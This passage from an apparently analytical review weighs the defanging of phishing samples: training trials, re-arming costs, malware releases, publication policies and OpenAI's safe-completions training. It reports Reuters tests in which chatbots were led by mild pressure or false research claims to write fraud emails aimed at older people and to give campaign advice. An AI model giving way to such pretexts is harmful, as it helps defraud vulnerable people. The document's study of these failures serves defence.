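If the Tarnwick parcel email has few cues, it is hard to detect for a receptionist who signs for deliveries every day, because it fits the job well. The same email rates as medium for a night nurse who never receives parcels at work, because the fit is weak.

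The scale can also describe what defanging does. An unfilled [NAME] adds a cue, which makes the email easier to detect. Swapping a firm that the recipient deals with for Fennick Post weakens the fit. Rozema and Davis similarly thought that unfilled template fields made the story less believable in two of their own test emails, one about a shared Word document and one about a shared video recording. They didn't test this by sending the same emails with the fields filled in.

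Click rates vary enough to need such a scale. Slides from NIST show rates from 3.2% to 49.3% for ten simulated emails. According to *Phishing difficulty explained*, a help page from the training vendor CybSafe, the original research associated click rates under 10% with the emails that were easiest to spot, 11.6% to 18% with moderately difficult ones, and 19% or more with the hardest. These bands came from particular workforces, so an employer shouldn't expect its own staff to match them.

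Rozema and Davis present their trial as the first validation of the scale in a large organisation. Employees clicked on 7.0% of the easy emails, 8.7% of the medium ones and 15.0% of the hard ones. These results would strongly support the scale if the ratings followed it, but applying NIST's grid to the scores in the paper's appendix gives a different rating for 14 of the 18 emails. For example, a notice about an undelivered email has some cues and a strong fit, which should make it hard, but the researchers list it as easy. They list two emails about security vulnerabilities as hard, although many cues and a weak fit should make them easy.

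The appendix may contain errors. As printed, it supports only the weaker conclusion that some emails draw many more clicks than others. This trial doesn't show that the scale predicts which emails will succeed, though the scale could still be useful for planning a fair series of tests.

Better machine writing may also make the scale less informative. Rozema and Davis point out that language models can write phishing without the poor grammar that raters have traditionally counted as a cue. If most phishing has few visible cues, the rating will depend mainly on the fit.

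### Studies with better results

Some studies are more encouraging. *Evaluating Organizational Phishing Awareness Training on an Enterprise Scale* (Hillman, Harel and Toch, 2023) followed employees through repeated simulations and found that their failure rates fell over time. Ho and colleagues object that the study had no true control group, so the rates may have fallen only because the later emails were weaker. They make the same objection to an early study that helped make embedded training popular. Siadati and colleagues' 2017 analysis of 19,000 employees also found a benefit, but it relied on a statistical model to make up for the lack of a randomised design.

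Some of the positive results come from comparisons with untrained people. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) summarises an experiment by Jensen and colleagues that compared ordinary rule-based training with mindfulness training. Ten days later, participants received a simulated email asking for their university login details. Those with mindfulness training were less likely to fall for it than those with rule-based training or no training. This suggests that the kind of lesson matters, although one test after ten days is little evidence of how people would respond over the following year.

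Earlier results are mixed. *Sixteen Years of Phishing User Studies* (2021) lists a study of 892 people in which an institution's awareness training had no effect over 10 days but improved results over 63 days. The review also lists a training video that made no difference and a game that helped where conventional material did not. Many of these studies were small, and several tested people on websites or in a laboratory rather than through their own inboxes.

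Laboratory volunteers also give lessons far more attention than employees do. Ho and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment in which people spent 15 minutes on the training, while half of the hospital's lessons lasted less than 10 seconds. Success in a laboratory may therefore show that people can learn from phishing lessons, even if they seldom do at work.

Vendors also report improvements, but their reports are weak evidence. Lain and colleagues noted in 2021 that companies selling embedded training claimed benefits without publishing controlled experiments. Without a comparison with untrained staff who received the same emails, a fall in click rate could have nothing to do with training, like the drop from the vacation email to the Outlook one.

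### What realism buys, and what it costs

A surprise test email shows what people do when they are busy with something else, which a labelled example or an announced quiz can't show.

Simulated phishing also gives employees practice in reporting. In the 2021 trial, employees used a button in their email program to report suspicious messages. About 10% of the reports of simulated emails arrived within five minutes, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. Employees kept reporting at a steady rate throughout the 15 months. During the last five months, their reports of real phishing would have revealed 252 large campaigns soon after they began. An organisation can therefore benefit from employees who report phishing even if others still click.

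People can only practise on a realistic phishing email by being deceived, and that can cause trouble even when the link is harmless. Lain and colleagues had planned a further email that imitated a fraudulent request from the chief executive. It caused "unwanted confusion inside the company", and the company cancelled it. The confusion came from the message itself, so removing the payload didn't prevent it.

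Ho and colleagues cite interviews in which employees welcomed the chance to practise with these tests, and other studies that found stress, fatigue and less confidence in handling phishing among staff. The tests also take up staff and security teams' time. The hospital assured employees that their results would not affect their jobs. Dameff (2025), one of the hospital researchers, argues in the presentation *Pwning Phishing Training Through Scientific Lure Crafting* that employers should stop punishing people who fail. That seems right, given that more than half of the hospital's staff eventually clicked.

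Employers can limit the distress by ruling out some pretexts. Managers at the financial technology company excluded family emergencies and other highly distressing subjects. This is also defanging, but it drops whole subjects instead of changing names or links. It is sensible for a workplace, but criminals do use these subjects, so the click rates may understate how often the most distressing lures would work.

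The hospital could send its staff convincing imitations of DocuSign and OneDrive messages because they went only to its own employees and led to a harmless page. Its contract with Proofpoint, the vendor that supplied the emails, did not allow the researchers to publish them, so other researchers have only short descriptions to work from. Private tests can therefore be very realistic, but they do little to relieve the shortage of good public samples.

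### Why the lessons did so little

The control groups in these trials received the same realistic emails as everyone else, so the trials measured what a lesson added, not whether realistic samples teach. They show that a realistic sample and a short lesson are not enough to change behaviour much. No group practised on emails with placeholders or invented brands instead, so the trials leave open whether people would have learned even less from a defanged sample.

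A useful lesson might also have had only a small measured effect because, for much of the hospital trial, most employees in the trained groups had not seen one. Only those who clicked received a lesson, and by the start of the second month about one in ten had done so. Suppose those people would normally click 20% of the time and the lesson cut their rate to 10%. The whole group's click rate would fall by only 1 percentage point. More than half had seen a lesson by the end, so this dilution can't hide a dramatic effect over the whole trial, but it could hide a moderate one. The trial by Rozema and Davis avoided this problem by training everyone in the trained groups, but its control group was too small to settle whether the training helped.

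The lessons that did appear got little attention. Depending on the format, 37% to 51% were recorded as lasting zero seconds, though software that blocks the page's timer may account for some of these. Employees completed only 24% of the lessons. People who had completed an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later email than people who had received one without finishing it, which is about the difference between a 10% and an 8% chance of clicking.

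This benefit may reflect who finishes lessons more than what the lessons teach. Ho and colleagues doubt that this is the full explanation, since people who finished a page of tips showed no such benefit. But finishing the tips took one click, while finishing the interactive lesson meant answering every question, so the people who did so may have been unusually careful to begin with. The same data also contain a worrying result, that each additional page of tips someone completed went with 18.5% higher odds of a later click. Selection is a problem here too, because only people who keep clicking can complete many lessons, and adjusting for their earlier failures may not fully correct for that.

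The control groups had some training too, because all hospital employees had to take a yearly security course. On average, 84% were up to date with it when a test arrived. How recently someone had taken the course made no clear difference to whether they clicked. A control employee who landed on an error page might also have guessed that the email was a test. The yearly course and such guesses would both shrink the gap that an additional lesson could produce.

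Another possibility is that employees mostly know what phishing looks like but aren't looking for it. Lain and colleagues interpret their 2024 trial this way. In that trial, a warning alone worked as well as a lesson, and even the most vulnerable employees felt that the lesson taught them nothing new. If the researchers are right, the details of the sample may matter less than the reminder, and a monthly message with an obviously defanged example might do nearly as much good as a realistic test, though none of the trials tried this.

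Warnings on the emails had a much larger effect. In the 2021 trial, a short notice that an email looked suspicious cut clicks from about 10.1% to 3.6%, and a longer notice listing the reasons did no better. But the company put these notices only on simulated phishing, not on real emails that its filter flagged as suspicious. As Lain and colleagues acknowledge, employees could have learned that a notice meant a test, much as a detector learns that [LINK] means phishing.

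Nearly all these results concern clicks on fake emails, so they don't show whether people got better at recognizing phishing or just became more distrustful of email in general. Employees in the 2021 trial also reported many harmless messages, and comparing those reports between the trained and control groups would be a simple way to check.

An employer could run the comparison proposed earlier for learners, between original and defanged examples, and count clicks on later test emails. With one test email per person and a click rate of about 10%, each group would need roughly 13,500 people for an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference. Sending each person several emails would reduce that number, but few employers could run the trial alone.

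## How far the alterations prevent misuse

Defanging works well against accidents, such as a student clicking on a phishing link. People who set out to misuse a sample are harder to stop, because they can undo the changes or get another sample. How much an alteration hinders them depends on what they have to replace.

| Alteration | What an attacker has to replace | Can a language model supply it? |
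|---|---|---|
| [LINK] | A working address with a fraudulent page behind it | It can give advice, but someone has to set up the site |
| [NAME] | The name of a new target | No, but mass mailings often do without names |
| Fictional brand | The name of a real company | Yes, though most attackers would know one anyway |
| Visible marker | Nothing | Not needed |
| Watermark | Nothing, though someone might trace the copy | It can paraphrase the text, which weakens the mark |
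| Operational steps withheld | Knowledge of how to run the campaign | Much of the knowledge, none of the equipment |

An imitator would have discarded much of this material anyway. Sending out the original Tarnwick email would direct victims and their money to the first criminal's page, so the imitator needs a new address whether the sample contains the old one or "[LINK]". Helen Marsh's name would be wrong for every other recipient. An imitator would want to keep a real company's name, but that is the easiest detail to restore.

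Some phishing emails have no link to remove. One example from Tan and colleagues' benchmark for email agents imitates a coworker's message and asks the reader to reply with an access key.

### What chatbots already supply

Attackers don't need a published sample if they can easily get a new one. In a 2025 investigation, Reuters reporters asked six chatbots for emails that would defraud older people (republished in Carrier Management, 2025). Most refused when the request made that purpose plain, but all six eventually wrote such emails, some after mild pressure or a false explanation of their purpose.

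Several of the answers were already partly defanged. Grok's email promoted an invented charity and came with a warning against real-world use. Gemini's included the words "for educational purposes only", and Meta AI's had placeholders instead of links.

The reporters worked with Fred Heiding, a phishing researcher at Harvard, to send nine of the emails to 108 older volunteers. About 11% clicked. One of them, an 85-year-old retired doctor, clicked on a Meta AI email about a discount programme for older people. That email originally had a placeholder instead of a link and named no famous company, but it still worked once the testers added a link.

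The 11% figure is imprecise, since it represents about 12 people and has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 18%. The reporters chose the nine emails they thought most likely to succeed from several dozen, and they counted clicks, not payments. No comparison group received emails from another source, so the test shows that chatbot emails can fool people, but not that they do so more often than emails criminals write themselves.

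Chatbots may have become stricter since 2025, but people could still generate phishing emails with models they download and run themselves. In the training experiments described earlier, researchers used two such models, DeepSeek-7B-Chat and Llama 3.1, to generate thousands of them.

### The cost of re-arming

The price of a substitute limits how much defanging can achieve. Suppose an attacker needs one minute to use an unaltered sample, three minutes to re-arm a defanged one and five minutes to get a similar email from a chatbot. Defanging costs that attacker two minutes. If a more thorough alteration raised the time for re-arming to an hour, the attacker would turn to the chatbot and lose only four. In general:

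added cost = min(cost of re-arming, cost of a substitute) − cost of using the unaltered sample

Defanging can achieve more when a sample is hard to replace. A chatbot can write a phishing email about a parcel in seconds, but it can't determine which of ten emails fooled the most people in a real workplace. In the trial at UC San Diego Health, click rates in the control group ranged from 1.6% to 31.0% depending on the email. Replacing every name and link in those emails would leave a ranking by click rate just as useful to an imitator, so publishers should consider what their success rates reveal as well as their samples.

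Sophos, a security company, used the substitute argument when it published malware. *SOREL-20M* (Harang and Rudd, 2020) describes a dataset covering nearly 20 million Windows programs, including 9,919,251 malicious files that Sophos had altered so they would not run. *EMBER2024* (2025) calls this dataset the first large, labelled one to include disarmed malware.

Sophos AI's *Sophos-ReversingLabs (SOREL) 20 Million sample malware dataset* (2020) defends releasing its disabled malware files on the grounds that making them run again would take "knowledge, skill, and time", and that attackers could get malware faster and more cheaply elsewhere. The files had also been in circulation for some time, so Sophos AI expected that antivirus companies would recognise most of them and that the servers they contacted would be gone. Sophos' *Sharing threat intelligence gives defenders an edge* also argues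 that attackers have cheaper options than making disabled malware run again.

These are the publisher's expectations and are not based on measurements of misuse. The point about other sources is believable, though, because *EMBER2024* counts 41,680,896 files available for download from VirusShare, another malware collection.

An altered phishing email is easier to restore than a disabled program. The program does nothing until someone with technical skill repairs it, whereas the email works through its wording, which the alterations leave largely intact. Restoring the email therefore takes no more skill than ordinary writing.

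Published samples are also harder to recognize when they are text. Sophos AI published a fingerprint of each malicious file, which antivirus companies can use to identify the original. A mail filter could similarly block exact copies of a published email, but an imitator can reword the email so that it still works.

The malware release is a working example of the earlier suggestion to replace each link with a description of its properties. Sophos AI extracted technical details from the malicious files before altering them, so those details still describe the originals.

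Harang and Rudd left the harmless programs out of the release because of possible intellectual property problems. Researchers who develop their own way of measuring the files can compare how much malware different detectors catch, but they can't calculate false alarm rates without finding harmless programs elsewhere. A detector could also learn to recognize the disabling change instead of the malware itself, since only the malicious files contain that change.

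### What phishing researchers publish

Pajola and colleagues published everything, including the E-PhishLLM emails and the code and instructions for generating more. They acknowledge that criminals could use parts of the system but consider the added risk minimal, because real attackers already know that language models can write phishing in bulk.

Elsewhere, they warn that the system could help attackers tailor emails to a real organisation and that it lowers the expertise needed for a sophisticated attack. Both claims could be true if criminals already have equally good tools. But knowing that a system is possible is different from having a working one, and the paper does not measure how much time the published system would save attackers. The argument is stronger for the emails, which address invented employees of invented companies, than for the software that wrote them.

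Tan and colleagues instead published the instructions that generated their phishing emails, along with the test software and summary results, but withheld the emails, so readers don't get a ready-made collection. They admit that a determined person could use the instructions to produce similar emails, and call withholding them a "friction-raising measure" rather than a complete safeguard. They justify publishing the rest by arguing that anyone with paid access to commercial models could already run the same kind of optimisation.

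That policy seems to withhold the less dangerous material. A fixed batch of emails about fictional firms is of limited use to a criminal, while instructions refined against email agents can produce new messages indefinitely. Withholding the emails also stops outsiders from checking them for giveaways. It may deter someone who would copy a finished email but wouldn't run a generator, though this protection is probably small because chatbots also provide finished emails.

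Park and colleagues had a stronger reason to withhold the raw emails in their corpus. Real people had received and reported those emails, and some contained live links. Even if no criminal downloaded them, releasing them unaltered could have exposed the recipients or led a reader to a working phishing site.

### Reported misuse

The clearest accounts of misuse involve text that criminals obtained directly from a chatbot. Three people who had been forced to work in scam compounds in Southeast Asia told Reuters that they routinely used ChatGPT there to translate, play a role and answer victims' questions convincingly. Anthropic told Reuters that it had caught and banned scammers who were using Claude for phishing campaigns.

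The available figures are harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues' survey of machine-written phishing cites an industry report in which 82.6% of the phishing emails examined showed signs of AI use. It also cites click rates of up to 54% for AI-assisted campaigns, compared with about 12% for traditional ones. Emails that show signs of AI use may not have involved AI, and the higher click rates could come from better-chosen targets as well as better writing.

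Chen and colleagues also cite more than $10.3 million in reported losses in 2025 from phishing that involved language models. Americans aged 60 and over lost at least $4.9 billion to online fraud in 2024, according to FBI data used by Reuters. The two figures cover different years and groups of people. The smaller one probably misses many cases, because victims rarely know whether a language model wrote the message that fooled them.

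None of these accounts describes a criminal copying a sample from a research dataset or a course. That fits the argument that new text is easy to produce, but copying could also go unnoticed because nobody compares criminals' emails with published samples. Researchers could check by searching a large collection of reported phishing, such as the one Park and colleagues analysed, for close matches to released emails. This search would find lightly edited copies but miss thorough rewrites.

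### Leaving out the operational steps

Withholding the case notes on the Tarnwick email removes only the account of how the sender ran the campaign. Chen and colleagues draw a similar boundary in their survey, which covers the text of phishing messages but not how attackers register domains, deliver the messages or collect stolen passwords.

Withholding operational steps hinders beginners more than organised gangs. A beginner with a persuasive fake parcel-delivery email still has to get it into inboxes and collect the money. A scam compound already has people and equipment for that, and the workers who spoke to Reuters used ChatGPT largely for help with language.

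Language models have weakened this protection as well. Grok, Meta AI, ChatGPT and DeepSeek all gave the reporters detailed advice on running a fraud campaign from start to finish. But a scammer still has to set up a website, send thousands of emails and open an account to receive payments, and a company can intervene at each step. The retired doctor in the Reuters test had given his card details to a real scammer the previous Christmas, after an email claimed he owed a delivery fee, but his bank blocked the $200 charge.

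Ordinary recipients need few of the details that the alterations remove. Helen Marsh has to suspect the email, check with the real parcel company and report the message, and knowing how the sender evaded a filter would not help her with any of this. She would benefit more from knowing what a fraud can look like to its victim. For example, a fraudulent page may send people to a genuine website after taking their information, so reaching the real site doesn't mean that nothing was stolen. A teacher can explain this without showing how to build the page.

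People who investigate attacks need much more. An analyst tracing the Tarnwick campaign would want the full headers, original addresses and arrival times of the messages. A bank's fraud team would want to know where the payments went. A developer whose detector uses delivery data can't train it without that data.

Publishers can serve many of these people by releasing evidence of an attack and withholding instructions for carrying it out. An analyst can use the fact that an email came from a domain registered the previous day, but an imitator learns very little from it. An imitator would learn far more from a walkthrough of how the sender prepared the domain and got past a particular filter. The wallet addresses that Park and colleagues published and the malicious web addresses in CISA's malware report are both evidence. The distinction isn't always clear, because a detailed enough record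 of an attack also shows how to repeat it.

### Language models that leave out the steps

OpenAI has trained its models to make a similar distinction in their answers. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which OpenAI used for GPT-5. OpenAI's earlier models learned to comply or refuse based on the apparent intent of a request, which worked badly for questions with both honest and harmful uses. For example, o3 gave a full technical answer to a question about igniting fireworks material, but flatly refused when the same question was worded more suspiciously.

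The newer method judges the answer instead of the request. In the final stage of training, each answer gets a score *h* for helpfulness and a score *s* for compliance with the safety policy, both from 0 to 1. The model's reward is the product:

r = h × s

A detailed but clearly forbidden answer might score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so it would receive a reward of 0. A general overview that scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety would receive 0.6. A bare refusal is safe but unhelpful, so the model does better by explaining its refusal and offering a safe alternative.

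Under OpenAI's policy for illegal activity, the test is whether an answer would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. A user who asks which methods car thieves use can get a broad overview of well-known ones, but a user who announces a plan to cause harm should get a polite refusal, even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

Yuan and colleagues used about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users to compare two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. The version trained on safe completions was safer when the user's intent was unclear and about as safe otherwise, though it was slightly less safe on openly malicious requests about illegal activity. Its safe answers were also more helpful, especially on malicious requests, where it scored more than one point higher on a four-point scale and gave explanations and alternatives instead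 of bare refusals.

Another language model produced those scores, so the researchers also asked people to rate answers to 2,000 requests about illegal activity. The table gives these ratings. The second pair of models differed in many ways besides safety training.

| Comparison | Answers rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, trained to refuse | 87% | 30% |
| Small model, safe completions | 90% | 53% |
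| o3, trained to refuse | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking, safe completions | 90% | 56% |

GPT-5 Thinking's remaining mistakes also tended to be less serious. On 620 requests related to biological risks, 14.7% of its unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. OpenAI ran all these tests on its own models, although the human reviewers did not see its safety policy.

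The main results group phishing with other illegal activity, so they don't show how well the method handles requests for deceptive samples. The method suits explanations better than examples. A model can describe in general terms how parcel scams work, but a sample email is already a finished product. When Reuters tested GPT-5, the model first refused to write deceptive emails to older people. After Reuters persisted a little, it wrote three fundraising emails from a fictional charity, with spaces for the links. Like a defanged sample, the emails had no real brand or working address, but they supplied the persuasive text.

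*ALTSTEER* (2026) proposes keeping the refusal but making it explanatory and constructive. A teacher who asked such a model for a phishing email might get a good explanation of how the trick works, but would still have to find an example elsewhere.

Developers' statements to Reuters in 2025 left little room for phishing examples. Anthropic said its usage policy prohibits using Claude to generate phishing scams, and OpenAI said its model refuses requests that break its anti-fraud rules. Google said phishing content from Gemini had violated its policies and that it had retrained the chatbot, even though Gemini had labelled its email educational. In the statements Reuters quoted, none of the companies said what a teacher preparing a class may ask for.

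In practice, chatbots sometimes write deceptive samples when asked. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the defanged emails for the benchmark by Tan and colleagues. The Reuters reporters found that the same request could get a refusal in one session and a finished email in the next. This inconsistency makes chatbots an unreliable source of samples for teachers, and it means the companies behind them can't count on refusals to stop fraudsters.

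### Giving originals to vetted users

Instead of altering samples, an institution can restrict who receives them. A university could give its original phishing emails to researchers who identify themselves, explain their work and agree not to share the files. The university can check an applicant's claims by contacting their employer, whereas some chatbots in the Reuters test accepted a false claim that a request was for research because they had no way to check it.

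Controlled access keeps the addresses, brands and delivery data that defanging removes, but fewer people can use the samples. A security company could probably satisfy the vetting rules more easily than a schoolteacher or a small charity. Before their release, Harang and Rudd saw similar problems in malware research. Most researchers tested detectors on private collections, so nobody could compare their results directly, and the price of commercial sources left some with extremely small datasets.

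A single leak can undo the restriction. Putting a different identifying string in each user's copy might reveal who leaked it, unless that person removed the string. Vetted users can still see who is named in the emails, so replacing private names still makes sense.

Controlling access to an ordinary fake parcel-delivery email would achieve little, since a chatbot can write another one. Controlled access is easier to justify for live malicious addresses, private correspondence, detailed records of how a campaign operated and emails with unusually high success rates. These are harder for attackers to get, and investigators or detector developers may need them unaltered.

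The holder of an email collection could also keep the originals private, run other people's detectors on them, and return only the scores. It could publish defanged copies for teachers to use without applying for access.
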